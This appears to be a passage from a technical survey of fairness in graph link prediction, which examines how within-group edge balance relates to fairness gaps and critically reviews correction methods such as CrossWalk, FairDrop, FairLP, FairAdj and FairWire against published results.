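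$$P(v \to u) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{m(u)^b}{\sum_z m(z)^b} & \text{if } u \text{ is in } v\text{'s group} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha}{R}\,\dfrac{m(u)^b}{\sum_z m(z)^b} & \text{if } u \text{ is in another group} \end{cases}$$

Each sum runs over v's neighbours in the same group as u. The setting α is the total probability of crossing to another group, and b controls how strongly walks are biased towards people near a group boundary.

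In the office network, Bea knows only Ada, Cleo and Dina. An ordinary walk or Fairwalk moves from Bea to each of them with probability 1/3. If m comes from two-step walks and b is 1, CrossWalk moves to Ada with probability 0.08, to Cleo with 0.34 and to Dina, who knows two men, with 0.58.

Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that an α below the existing share of crossing ties makes crossing rarer. One of their networks joins 344 Rice University students aged 20 and 97 aged 18 or 19. By their edge counts, 11% of the older group's ties and 63% of the younger group's go to the other group. An α of 0.5, which they use in some experiments on this network, therefore makes crossing more likely for the older students but less likely for the younger ones. An α near 1 can also be too high, because with two groups a walk then crosses at almost every step and is usually back in its starting group after two.

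There is little direct evidence that CrossWalk makes link prediction fairer. Khajehnejad and colleagues report lower disparity than Fairwalk with slightly lower accuracy, but they measure disparity as the variance in accuracy across types of link, so a perfect predictor would score zero in any network, however segregated. *[Re] CrossWalk*, a re-implementation, reproduced the fairness claim only in part, and not for link prediction. *Reproducibility study of the Fairness-enhanced Node Representation Learning* also finds that disparity falls, but notes that the randomness of the walks makes it hard to judge how closely its results match the original ones. Marey and colleagues did find CrossWalk among the fairest methods on generated friendship networks, though it placed fewer true links in the top ten.

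Vetter, Forth and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Through Controlled (Un)Awareness in Node Embeddings*, tested how much group information CrossWalk leaves in the embeddings by trying to infer people's locations in nine subgraphs of the Pokec social network. With α = 0.01, location was easier to infer than from plain node2vec embeddings. With α = 0.99 and walks strongly biased towards group boundaries, it was harder to infer, and members of small groups became almost impossible to identify. As a control, they also predicted age, and no setting did this better than node2vec.

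Even at its strongest settings, CrossWalk mixed only places that were close together, probably because it can only reweight existing edges and very few edges connected distant towns.

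## How well edge balance predicts unfairness in measured networks

If edge balance drives unfair link prediction, networks with a larger excess of within-group edges should have larger fairness gaps. Published experiments mostly fit this pattern, but the best-known datasets are poor evidence for it because the experiments on them also differ in their models, groups and how they calculate the gap.

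### The common test networks

Eight networks appear often in this research. Cora and Citeseer link scientific articles by citation, with articles grouped by topic. Amazon Photo and Amazon Computer link products that customers often buy together, with products grouped by type. UCSD34 and Berkeley13 are Facebook friendship networks from American universities, with users grouped by gender. Pokec-z and Pokec-n are samples of the Slovak social network Pokec, with users grouped by region.

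| Network | Groups | Within-group edges | Between-group edges | Ratio | Assortativity | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 topics | 4,280 | 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.77 | 27.0% | 9.1% |
| Citeseer | 6 topics | 3,370 | 1,180 | 2.8 | 0.67 | 27.4% | 7.4% |
| Amazon Photo | 8 product types | 98,500 | 20,600 | 4.8 | 0.79 | 32.7% | 8.0% |
| Amazon Computer | 10 product types | 191,100 | 54,800 | 3.5 | 0.68 | 23.7% | 5.5% |
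| UCSD34 | 2 genders | 56,776 | 51,607 | 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Berkeley13 | 2 genders | 33,132 | 27,542 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Pokec-z | 2 regions | 39,370 | 1,730 | 22.8 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Pokec-n | 2 regions | 29,220 | 1,422 | 20.5 | 0.90 | – | – |

The rounded edge counts follow from the totals and within-group shares in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* and *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*. The exact counts are from the 2022 paper by Kose and Shen, who also measured the two Facebook gaps. The gaps for the first four networks are from their 2024 experiments in *FairWire*. None of the models had a fairness correction.

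Anyone who reuses these datasets should check how each paper counts edges. *FairWire* lists 10,556 edges for Cora because it counts every edge in both directions. The 2022 paper lists 7,392, almost exactly 70% of that number, so it may count only the edges in a training set. The 2022 paper's ratio of within-group to between-group edges, 4.2, is still close to the 4.3 in the table.

In the table, the assortativity coefficient and the statistical parity gap seem strongly related. The four networks grouped by topic or product type have coefficients between 0.67 and 0.79 and gaps between 24% and 33%. The two grouped by gender have coefficients below 0.1 and gaps below 1%.

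The raw ratios understate this contrast. Cora has seven groups, and randomly pairing its edge ends would put only about 17% of edges within groups, a ratio of 0.2 to 1. The observed ratio of 4.3 to 1 is about twenty times that. In UCSD34, random pairing would give 1.05 to 1, close to the observed 1.1 to 1.

Among the first four networks, the pattern is less clear. Amazon Photo has the highest assortativity and the largest ΔSP. But Citeseer has about the same ΔSP as Cora, although it is less homophilous. Amazon Computer is about as homophilous as Citeseer but has a smaller ΔSP. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, especially when they also differ in size, density and number of groups.

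The Pokec networks have the most one-sided edge balance, at more than 20 to 1, but the gaps Kose and Shen published for them are for node classification. Their models predicted each person's field of work, and ΔSP between the two regions was 6.2% for Pokec-z and 8.9% for Pokec-n with the method they set out to improve. These gaps can't be compared with Cora's 27%, because they come from predictions about individuals, not pairs.

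### Two gaps for the same network

Published fairness gaps for Cora differ between experiments. In 2022, Kose and Shen trained a two-layer graph neural network on it, randomly dropping some edges during training, and found a ΔSP of 57.2% and a ΔEO of 36.2%. In 2024, a one-layer network had a ΔSP of 27.0% and a ΔEO of 9.1%. The edge balance was the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from the models and the measurement.

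Part of the difference may come from how the two papers define the gap. The 2022 definition compares yes-or-no predictions for the two kinds of pair, while the 2024 definition averages predicted probabilities over pairs drawn from the whole graph. The two models also differed in depth and accuracy, with an AUC of 90.5% in 2022 and 94.4% in 2024.

The choice of candidate pairs can matter even more. In Cora, only about one pair in 700 has an edge, so a perfect predictor scored over all pairs would have a ΔSP below 1%. If the candidates were instead equal numbers of true links and random non-links, about 81% of the links and 17% of the non-links would join articles on the same topic. A perfect predictor would then predict links for 83% of same-topic pairs and 19% of the others, for a ΔSP of 64%. A ΔSP of 27% is therefore far above a perfect predictor's score over all pairs, but less than half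 its score over the balanced candidates.

Comparisons within a single experiment are safer. The 2022 experiment also covered Citeseer and Pubmed, a third citation network. ΔSP was 57% on Cora, 46% on Pubmed and 43% on Citeseer, and the edge ratios were 4.2, 4.1 and 2.9. Edge balance predicts this order, although Pubmed's ΔSP is close to Citeseer's while its edge ratio is close to Cora's.

### Why the Facebook gaps are so small

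Because of the scoring method, the Facebook results are far from proof that a balanced network gives fair predictions.

For these networks, Kose and Shen first trained embeddings without a link prediction task, by making each person's embedding agree across two altered copies of the graph. They then joined two people's embeddings end to end and gave the combined list to a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Before it is converted to a probability, the score for a pair is therefore a number for the first person plus a number for the second, and neither number depends on whether the two people are alike.

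Suppose the women's numbers average 0.6 and the men's average 0.2. Two women then score 1.2 on average, and two men score 0.4. If there are as many pairs of women as pairs of men, same-gender pairs average 0.8, the same as pairs of a woman and a man. The raw scores would have no statistical parity gap even if every friendship in the network were between people of the same gender.

The groups in UCSD34 differ in size, with 2,364 and 1,768 members, so a small gap can arise if one gender is more popular. Squashing the scores or turning them into yes-or-no predictions can also create a gap. But the model has no direct way to learn that people prefer friends of their own gender, or friends who resemble them in any other way. This limitation may also be why its AUC was only about 72% on UCSD34 and 70% on Berkeley13.

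*FairWire*'s models for Cora used a dot product, which can reward similarity. The 27% gap on Cora and the 0.5% gap on UCSD34 therefore come from different scoring rules as well as networks with different edge balance. A dot-product model might also have a small gap on UCSD34, where gender has little to do with friendship, but this experiment can't confirm that.

The groups also differ in kind. An article's topic is a good reason to cite it, and the description words that the models received as features largely reveal the topic. A Cora predictor with no gap between same-topic and cross-topic pairs would have to ignore useful information. Gender is a much weaker guide to who is friends with whom in UCSD34, and people have reason to want a recommender to disregard it.

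### Six predictors on three gender networks

A better comparison uses the same predictors on several networks with the same kind of group. *FairLP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for three networks of people grouped by gender. They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who proposed dyadic fairness.

| Network | People | Edges | Ratio of within to between | Density within | Density between | Assortativity |
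|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google+ | 4,417 | 119,582 | 4.2 | 1.7% | 0.53% | 0.54 |
| Facebook | 1,050 | 24,191 | 2.8 | 6.4% | 2.3% | 0.48 |
| DBLP (co-authors) | 10,000 | 37,430 | 5.5 | 0.096% | 0.034% | 0.38 |

The last column follows from each network's modularity, a related measure of homophily listed in the paper. The Facebook network here is far more divided by gender than UCSD34 or Berkeley13, so gender homophily varies between Facebook friendship networks.

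The six predictors use only the edges. The simplest counts the neighbours two people have in common. The Adamic–Adar index also counts common neighbours but gives less weight to those who know many people. PageRank scores a pair by how often a random walk from one person visits the other. Node2vec and DeepWalk compute embeddings from random walks, while LINE computes them from direct and shared neighbours. The researchers trained each predictor on 60% of the edges and tested it on the rest.

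Every predictor was worse at finding links between women and men than links between people of the same gender. The statistical parity gap ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.19 to 0.30, always in favour of same-gender pairs. These gaps were hard to see from overall accuracy, with AUC between 77% and 97%. LINE's equal opportunity gap on the Facebook network was about 0.25. With a gap of that size, a predictor that found 80% of the hidden same-gender friendships would find only 55% of the mixed ones.

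The equal opportunity gap is more informative because it covers only real ties. Mixed ties are rarer than same-gender ties in all three networks, but that alone does not explain why a predictor would miss a larger share of them. A predictor that counts common neighbours does this if friends of the same gender have more friends in common than friends of different genders do.

No predictor had the largest or smallest gap on every network. Counting common neighbours gave a statistical parity gap of 0.21 on Facebook and 0.24 on DBLP, even though DBLP has the lower assortativity. DBLP's edge ratio is more one-sided, but this is partly because only 22% of its authors are women.

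### Is unequal density the cause?

Li and colleagues then tested whether the difference in density between the two kinds of pair causes the gap. The density of a kind of pair had a correlation of 0.67 with the rate at which predictors labeled such pairs as linked, and 0.62 with the share of true links they found.

These correlations are less informative than they look, because they rest on only six densities, from two kinds of pair in three networks, and most of the variation is between networks. For example, mixed pairs on Facebook are 24 times as likely to have an edge as same-gender pairs on DBLP. The theory concerns the imbalance within a network, which barely varied. In all three networks, same-gender pairs were between 2.8 and 3.4 times as likely to have an edge as mixed pairs. The data can show that this much imbalance goes with a gap of 0.2 or 0.3, but not that more imbalance brings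 a larger gap.

The team also used an additive noise model, a statistical test of causal direction. The test fits one variable as a function of the other plus random error, then does the reverse. The more plausible causal direction is the one in which the error looks unrelated to the input. A score of 1 means density causes the prediction rate, and −1 means the reverse. The scores were 0.96 for predicted links and 0.92 for true links found.

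The training graph exists before the predictor does, so the predictions can't have caused its density. Some third property of the networks, such as the way friends cluster, could still be responsible for the gap, and testing one causal direction against the other can't rule that out.

Changing the density and retraining is a better test. When the researchers edited the training graphs to make the two densities equal, the statistical parity gap shrank for all six predictors, by between 3% and 67%. Another editing method, which left homophily almost unchanged, did not shrink the gap in most cases. Unequal density is therefore very likely one cause of the gap, though how much it contributes varies widely between predictors.

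### Growing a thousand networks

Three networks, or even eight, can't separate the effect of edge balance from everything else that differs between them. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *TopoFair*, therefore generated networks in which they could set homophily directly. They modelled them on three real cases:

- **Opinion:** 1,222 political blogs, grouped into left and right, with an assortativity of 0.81.
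- **Friendship:** 1,034 Facebook users, grouped by gender, with an assortativity of 0.06.
- **Collab:** the 860 researchers and their co-authorships from 2017 to 2022, grouped by a gender inferred from first names, with an assortativity of 0.10.

The generator extends the Barabási–Albert model, in which a network grows one node at a time and newcomers prefer to link to nodes that already have many edges. Two parameters control the groups. The first, α, is the share of nodes in one of the two groups. The second, β, is the strength of homophily. A newcomer chooses an existing node v with a probability proportional to

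$$\deg(v) + \mathbb{1}\{\text{same group}\}\,(e^{\beta} - 1)$$

where deg(v) is the degree of v and the second term is a bonus that only members of the newcomer's own group receive. At β = 0 the bonus is zero and groups make no difference.

The bonus is the same size however many ties a person has. At β = 2 it is 6.4, so a newcomer from the same group is more than twice as likely as one from the other group to choose a person with five ties, but only 6% more likely to choose a person with 100. The homophily in these networks therefore comes mostly from ties to less popular people, while hubs attract both groups almost equally.

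Two further features make the networks more realistic. A newcomer can enter through an "anchor", a first acquaintance, and then link mainly to people near the anchor, which produces clusters of friends. The number of ties also varies between newcomers. It is random in the Opinion and Collab cases, with an average and spread that match the real network, and rises with the anchor's popularity in the Friendship case.

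Marey and colleagues prove that expected assortativity rises with β, assuming β does not affect how within-group edges divide between the two groups. Their proof squares each entry in the table of edge shares, whereas Newman's formula squares each group's total. The result still holds when this is corrected, because Newman's coefficient also rises with the within-group share under the same assumption.

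With the other settings fixed, they combined 32 values of α with 32 values of β, which gave 1,024 networks for each case. They trained node2vec, SVD and a graph convolutional network on each one and measured fairness on lists of ten recommendations per person.

### Predicting the gap from the network

The researchers calculated fourteen structural measures for each network. These included assortativity and comparisons of the two groups' average degree, closeness to the rest of the network, and access to information spreading along random walks. The researchers then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each fairness gap from these measures.

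The table below gives R², the share of the variation in the gap that the regression accounts for, for the three link predictors. It also gives the R² of a regression on assortativity alone, as a percentage of the first R².

| Case | R² for ΔSP | R² for ΔEO | Assortativity alone, ΔSP | Assortativity alone, ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 0.99–1.00 | 0.91–0.93 | 93–97% | 89–95% |
| Friendship | 0.99 | 0.97 | 81–89% | 95–97% |
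| Collab | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93–0.96 | 83–95% | 97% |

Assortativity alone accounted for about 80% of the variation in ΔSP even in the weakest case, SVD on the Friendship networks. This is the best evidence so far that edge balance predicts unfairness, and the relationship holds for three quite different kinds of link predictor.

The R² values near 1 are not very surprising, because within each case the 1,024 networks differ only in α, β and chance. Fourteen measures of a network are more than enough to infer α and β. If the gap changes smoothly with those two settings, a flexible regression will predict it almost perfectly, whichever structural properties produce it. Assortativity predicts the gap well partly because it tracks β closely.

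R² also depends on the range of networks in the sample. The generated networks run from almost no homophily to a great deal, so differences in homophily outweigh other differences. Real networks can be much more alike. For example, UCSD34, Berkeley13 and the real network behind the Friendship case all have assortativity coefficients between 0 and 0.1. Assortativity would probably explain much less of the variation in ΔSP among networks like these because it varies so little.

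The importance scores from the random forests point to some exceptions. Assortativity mattered most for ΔSP in the Opinion networks with every link predictor. Heterogeneity, which compares how mixed the two groups' neighbourhoods are, mattered most in the Friendship networks with the graph convolutional network. For ΔEO with node2vec on the Opinion networks, importance was spread across several measures.

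### Methods designed to be fair

Marey and colleagues tested six fairness correction methods on a smaller set of 256 networks per case, from 16 values each of α and β. The methods' fairness varied much more than their accuracy from one network to the next. A method that is fair on one network may therefore be much less fair on another that looks similar, even if its accuracy hardly changes.

The best method also depended on the case. In the politically divided Opinion networks, DeBayes, FLIP and MORAL were more accurate than the other methods and had a lower ΔSP. DeBayes gives the model the known patterns of degree and group during training so that the embeddings don't need to encode them. It then withholds those patterns when it scores pairs. FLIP trains embeddings against a second model trained to distinguish the groups. MORAL, by Mattos and colleagues, trains separate models for different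 kinds of pairs.

In the Friendship networks, FLIP and CrossWalk were among the fairest methods, but FLIP lost AUC. In the Collab networks, only DeBayes improved both fairness measures without losing much accuracy. FairAdj, which reweights the edges, and MORAL lost accuracy there. The sixth method, UGE, did not stand out in any of the three cases.

Marey and colleagues conclude that a method works if it addresses the actual source of bias in a network. They argue, for example, that random walks in the Opinion networks get stuck among the hubs of one political camp, and that DeBayes avoids this by correcting for degree. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing which methods did well. Testing it would require switching off the degree correction and checking whether DeBayes loses its advantage.

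### What matters besides assortativity

Two networks with the same assortativity can differ in other ways. To find out whether those differences matter for fairness, Marey and colleagues ranked the networks by assortativity, by another structural property and by the fairness gap. They removed the part of the last two rankings that assortativity could predict, then correlated what was left. To judge significance, they repeatedly shuffled the networks' labels and recalculated the correlation.

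They concentrated on the ratio between the groups' power-law exponents, heterogeneity, and information unfairness. The ratio shows whether one group has more of the very popular members. Information unfairness is the extent to which random walks carry information more easily between some groups than others.

All three properties were associated with ΔSP at fixed assortativity, and networks with more inequality between the groups tended to have larger gaps. For ΔEO, the correlations were positive for some methods and cases and negative for others, so no property reliably predicted it. The researchers therefore conclude that homophily is not the only structural property that matters.

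That conclusion is sound, but the additional factor may largely be group size. The analysis holds assortativity fixed and lets α vary. Suppose two networks each have 100 people, an average of ten ties per person and an assortativity of 0.5. If the groups have 50 members each, a perfect predictor has a ΔSP of 0.10 over all pairs. If they have 90 and 10 members, with the same average number of ties per person in both groups, ΔSP is 0.06. Any property that changes with group size could therefore be correlated with ΔSP without affecting it directly.

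A person's heterogeneity score is 1 when half their neighbours are in each group and 0 when all are in the same group. If most of a person's ties are within their own group, the score is twice their share of between-group ties. In the 100-node graph with groups of 70 and 30, the score averages about 0.29 in the larger group and 0.67 in the smaller, only because the groups differ in size. Heterogeneity is therefore better understood as a second aspect of edge balance than as a separate source of bias.

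Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of an effect here, because with 256 networks a correlation of about 0.12 passes the usual 5% threshold.

### Do generated networks behave like real ones?

Researchers can vary one setting at a time in generated networks, which no collection of real networks allows. If raising β alone raises ΔSP, then that kind of homophily increases the gap in that kind of network. It is uncertain whether the same is true in real networks.

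Marey and colleagues checked whether their generator reproduces the structure of the three original networks. Assortativity matches well, at 0.82 against 0.81 for Opinion, 0.06 in both for Friendship, and 0.08 against 0.10 for Collab. The average number of ties is close for Opinion and Collab. But people in the generated Friendship network have 33 friends on average, compared with 52 in the real one, a large difference for methods that rely on shared friends.

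A generated network that matches a real one on a few averages may also miss what produces the gap. The generator assigns people to groups regardless of when they join, but those who join early gather the most ties. In a real research field, the longest-serving authors may be mostly men, so men would hold more of the central positions even if nobody preferred colleagues of their own gender. The generated networks also have only two groups, with equally strong preferences, and every tie runs both ways.

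In *FairWire*, Kose and Shen show how link predictions can change when a generated network replaces a real one. They used GraphMaker, a diffusion model, to imitate the two citation networks and the two Amazon networks. A diffusion model for graphs learns to undo random additions and deletions of edges, and can then turn a random graph into one that resembles its training data. Kose and Shen generated ten copies of each network, trained link predictors on the copies and tested the predictors on edges from the real network.

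| Network | ΔSP, original | ΔSP, generated | ΔEO, original | ΔEO, generated | AUC, original | AUC, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27.7% | 35.7% | 11.5% | 13.3% | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| Citeseer | 29.1% | 37.6% | 9.5% | 13.5% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| Amazon Photo | 32.6% | 33.5% | 8.2% | 10.0% | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| Amazon Computer | 22.9% | 23.6% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 96.1% | 94.0% |

Both gaps were larger with the generated graphs in all four cases, and Kose and Shen conclude that the diffusion model amplifies bias. The increase in ΔSP is clear for Cora and Citeseer, at more than eight percentage points. For the Amazon networks it is less than one point, which is no more than the usual variation between random splits. In their main experiment, averaged over five splits, the real Amazon Computer network had a ΔSP of 23.7%, slightly more than the generated copies.

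More homophily in the copies could explain the increase for the citation networks, but the paper gives no edge counts for them. A plot of one generated Cora graph shows mostly within-group edges, as in the real Cora.

Another possible explanation is that the generator copied the citation networks poorly. Kose and Shen measured how far each generated graph was from the original in clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other. For Cora the distance was 23, hardly better than the 24 for a random graph, and for Citeseer both distances were 14. For Amazon Photo it was 1.4, compared with 40 for a random graph. ΔSP rose sharply on the two networks whose clustering the generator failed to reproduce, and hardly at all on the one where it succeeded. A generated network may need to match more than the original's edge balance to have the same fairness gap, though three networks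 are too few to establish this.

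## Changing the edge balance to reduce the gap

Developers can change the edge balance before training, by deleting or adding edges, or during training, by reweighting edges or penalising one-sided predictions. Most of these methods reduced the statistical parity gap in published tests. However, a model can also have a small gap because its predictions carry little information, so a smaller gap alone does not show that correcting the edge balance worked.

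### Deleting edges

*FairDrop* hides a random selection of edges from the model during training, within-group edges more often than between-group edges. It needs only the list of edges and each person's group, and it adds little computation to training. Kose and Shen point out that FairDrop's settings do not depend on the network. If it hides 60% of within-group edges and 40% of between-group edges, the ratio of within-group to between-group edges falls by a third in every network, from 4 to 2.7 in the 100-node graph and from 22.8 to 15.2 in Pokec-z.

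In their 2022 paper, Kose and Shen calculate the deletion probabilities from the edge counts instead. If E_b is the number of between-group edges and E_k is the number inside group k, then

$$P(\text{delete}) = \begin{cases} 1-\pi & \text{for a between-group edge} \\[1ex] 1-\dfrac{E_b}{2E_k}\,\pi & \text{for an edge inside group } k \end{cases}$$

Kose and Shen set π to 1. This keeps every between-group edge and leaves each group with, on average, half as many internal edges as there are between-group edges, as the equal split requires.

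In the 100-node graph, this method deletes edges inside the larger group with probability 0.83 and edges inside the smaller group with probability 0.5. On average, 50 edges remain inside each group and 100 between them, which brings the assortativity coefficient to about zero. But the method removes 60% of all edges and leaves members of the larger group with about three ties each instead of ten.

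The formula fails if a group has too few internal edges. For Graph B, the variant with only 20 edges inside the smaller group and 100 between the groups, it gives a deletion probability of 1 − 100/40 = −1.5.

Scarce between-group edges are a more common problem. In Pokec-z, adaptive deletion would keep 3,460 of 41,100 edges, or about 8%. Kose and Shen therefore cap the deletion probabilities on the Pokec networks, but with the cap, deletion alone can't balance the edges. Their full method also masks revealing features, trains on a more balanced sample of people and adds edges. In node classification on Pokec-n, the full method had a ΔSP of 4.8% with deletion and 3.4% without. They explain that the sampling step already removes many within-group edges, so deleting more distorts the network.

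A model can also learn which edges to drop. *Drop Edges and Adapt* (Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane, 2023) starts from a trained link predictor and adds a small neural network, the sampler. For each edge, the sampler takes the embeddings of the two ends and decides, with some random noise, whether to keep the edge. The link predictor makes its predictions from the edges that remain. Training adjusts both the sampler and the predictor to reduce the prediction error plus a fairness penalty. The predictor is included because changing its edges without changing its weights made its performance unstable. Spinelli and colleagues report better accuracy and fairness on five network datasets.

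In its simplest form, their penalty is the covariance, across the network's edges, between a pair's score and a marker that is 1 for same-group pairs and 0 for mixed pairs. This equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average score between the two kinds of pair, where p is the share of edges within groups. A difference of 0.25 gives a penalty of 0.038 with Cora's edge balance but only 0.010 with Pokec-z's. Unless developers increase its weight, the penalty is therefore weakest in networks with the smallest share of between-group edges.

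### Adding edges

For networks too sparse to lose edges, Kose and Shen propose adding enough random between-group edges to match the number of within-group edges. They choose both ends of each new edge from people who already have a tie to the other group. In the 100-node graph, adding 300 edges gives 400 of each kind. The groups have different numbers of edge ends, so the assortativity coefficient falls to −0.07 rather than zero.

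The method would add 37,640 edges to Pokec-z, nearly doubling the total. All of them would go to the roughly 17% of members who already have a friend in the other region. The remaining members are the most segregated, but their immediate neighbourhoods would stay the same. The model would also treat tens of thousands of invented friendships as real.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community*, argue that a platform can't expect users to give up friends or accept many new ones. Their method, FairGuide, therefore adds only a few edges and deletes none. It works for two groups, as follows:

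1. Sort people into communities by their features.
2. Spread the community labels along the edges, so that each person's label also reflects those of their friends.
3. Measure how differently the two groups are distributed over the communities.
4. Estimate how an edge between each unlinked pair would change that difference.
5. Raise the scores of between-group pairs, add random noise, and insert the 100 edges with the highest scores.

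FairGuide repeats steps 2 to 5 until it reaches a limit, which was between 1.5% and 4% of the existing edges in the main experiments. The communities stand in for whatever a model might later predict. Adding an edge takes less than 0.02 seconds.

Lu and colleagues tested the edited networks on node classification. For comparison, they added the same number of edges either at random or with an ordinary link predictor. In the GitHub network, edges connect developers who follow each other, and developers are grouped by whether their country is developed or developing.

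| ΔSP in node classification | Original network | Random edges | Link predictor's edges | FairGuide's edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 12.5% | 11.0% | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| Pokec-z | 9.1% | 8.8% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| Pokec-n | 8.5% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 1.3% |

F1, a measure of classification accuracy, fell by less than one percentage point on each network. If 96% of Pokec-z friendships are within regions, as in the smaller sample, adding 1.5% more edges could lower the ratio of within-region to between-region edges only from about 23 to 17. Yet ΔSP fell by two thirds, so which edges are added must matter, as well as how many.

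Random between-group edges would be a better control than random edges, though. FairGuide favours between-group pairs, whereas about half of random edges join people from the same region when the two regions are similar in size. Lu and colleagues did test a version of FairGuide that starts from random communities, and it left a much larger gap. This suggests that FairGuide does more than add between-group edges.

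FairGuide's advantage over random edges was less consistent in community detection, where a standard algorithm divides the network into communities. On Pokec-n, FairGuide reduced the difference between the groups from 83% to 74%, but random edges reduced it to 76%. Lu and colleagues did not test link prediction, so it is uncertain whether FairGuide's edges would narrow the gap there.

### Equalising density in the training graph

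*FairLP*, the study of six predictors on three gender networks, combines deletion and addition. Its method takes a network with two groups and gives same-group and mixed pairs the same density of edges. Li and colleagues considered three target densities, which have quite different effects on the 100-node graph:

| Target density | Within-group edges deleted | Between-group edges added | Edges afterwards |
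|---|---|---|---|
| The lower of the two | 264 | 0 | 236 |
| Their average | 132 | 97 | 465 |
| The higher of the two | 0 | 195 | 695 |

The average gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy in their tests.

FairLP then weights each pair of people by the number of neighbours they have in common, and deletes or adds edges for the pairs with the lowest weights. This is meant to preserve as much as possible of the structure that link predictors rely on. It recalculates the weights after each change because deleting one friendship can remove a common neighbour from other pairs. The edited training graph works with any link predictor.

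The repeated recalculation takes a lot of computation because the DBLP network has about 17 million pairs of a woman and a man, and nearly all of them are candidates for a new edge. Li and colleagues cite a guarantee that choosing edges one at a time comes close to the best possible selection. But the guarantee doesn't apply to FairLP, because it is for maximising a function and FairLP minimises one.

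Although the edited graphs had equal densities, the statistical parity gap was still between 0.06 and 0.25 across the six predictors and three networks, and the equal opportunity gap was between 0.10 and 0.24. FairLP's choice of edges may partly explain this. It deletes friendships between people with few friends in common, which leaves close-knit circles of the same gender in place. Two people in such a circle still have many common neighbours, whatever the overall density.

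The loss of accuracy can also be large. Node2vec with FairLP had a statistical parity gap of 0.10 to 0.16 and an AUC of 78% to 81%. Fairwalk, which also builds on node2vec, had larger gaps of 0.19 to 0.22 but an AUC of 92% to 95%.

### Reweighting existing edges

FairAdj keeps the same edges but changes how much each one counts when a graph neural network averages neighbours. It comes from the Li and colleagues who proposed dyadic fairness. At the start, all of a person's neighbours have equal weights that add up to 1. FairAdj then alternates between accuracy and fairness:

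1. Keep the edge weights fixed and train the neural network to reconstruct the edges.
2. Keep the neural network fixed, score every pair of people, and adjust the edge weights to reduce the difference in average score between same-group and mixed pairs.
3. After each adjustment, correct each person's edge weights so that none is negative and they again add up to 1.

In the office network, Dina gives a weight of 0.2 each to herself, Bea, Cleo, Emil and Finn. Suppose an adjustment changes these weights to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2. FairAdj subtracts 0.04 from each to bring the total back to 1, so Emil and Finn end up with 0.36 each. Li and colleagues found that without this correction, the numbers in training could grow extremely large.

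FairAdj never adds an edge, because an invented one might mislead the neural network. This limits what it can do in a segregated network. Bea has no male friends, so no choice of weights can bring a man's embedding into her average. In Pokec-z, even if everyone with a friend in the other region gave all their weight to those friends, one round of averaging would still leave 66% of the gap between the regions' means.

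The gap is easier to reduce in UNC28, a university friendship network, because gender has little influence on its edges. Same-gender pairs are only 1.19 times as likely to have an edge as mixed pairs. FairAdj reduced the statistical parity gap from 2.2% to 1.5%, and the difference in the share of true friendships missed from 7.6% to 2.8%. AUC fell from 87.6% to 87.0%. Adjusting the edge weights for 20 rounds at a time instead of five made almost no difference.

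Scoring every pair also takes a lot of memory. Kose and Shen could not run FairAdj on Amazon Photo or Amazon Computer because it ran out of memory. The limit depends on the equipment and the implementation, since Li and colleagues included Pubmed in their experiments, which has 19,717 articles and 389 million entries in its table of scores.

### Penalising predicted edges

In *FairWire*, Kose and Shen leave the training graph as it is and apply the edge balance to the model's predictions. During training, the model processes a batch B of nodes at a time and predicts a probability Ã_ij for each pair. The penalty for the batch is

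$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FairWire}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{\substack{i,j\in B\\ i,j\in S_k}}\tilde A_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{N-|S_k|}\sum_{\substack{i,j\in B\\ i\in S_k,\; j\notin S_k}}\tilde A_{ij}\right|$$

The penalty is α₁ from the theorem, calculated from predicted probabilities and summed over the groups. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times this penalty, so a larger λ puts more emphasis on fairness.

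The penalty enforces only the ratio of within-group to between-group edges, which can be estimated from a batch. The full optimum also depends on the total number of edges, but to calculate that total, the model would have to predict every pair in the network at once. Kose and Shen write that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of nodes. It actually grows with the square of that number, which is still too much for a large network.

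The estimate depends on how many people from each group are in the batch, because the formula divides by the group sizes in the whole network. Suppose the groups have 70 and 30 members and the model gives every pair a probability of 0.1. A batch with seven people from the larger group and three from the smaller has a penalty of zero, but a batch with five from each has a penalty of 0.095, even though the model treats all pairs alike. Small batches therefore add noise, and batches that systematically over-represent a small group would push the model towards the wrong balance.

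Kose and Shen compared the penalty with three other methods. One was adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict people's groups and the link predictor is trained to make those predictions fail. Each entry in the table gives AUC, ΔSP and ΔEO, in percent, averaged over five random splits of the edges.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Amazon Photo | Amazon Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
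| No correction | 94.4 / 27.0 / 9.1 | 96.2 / 27.4 / 7.4 | 97.0 / 32.7 / 8.0 | 96.1 / 23.7 / 5.5 |
| Adversarial training | 87.8 / 24.3 / 3.0 | 93.5 / 14.0 / 6.5 | 96.2 / 29.6 / 8.0 | 95.6 / 22.7 / 4.7 |
| FairDrop | 94.1 / 7.9 / 4.1 | 95.9 / 13.8 / 5.6 | 95.4 / 28.6 / 8.5 | 95.6 / 21.3 / 4.3 |
| FairAdj | 82.0 / 14.8 / 7.4 | 84.8 / 16.0 / 5.9 | out of memory | out of memory |
| FairWire penalty | 92.2 / 4.8 / 2.1 | 96.0 / 8.6 / 1.3 | 97.3 / 27.8 / 7.1 | 96.1 / 20.4 / 4.2 |
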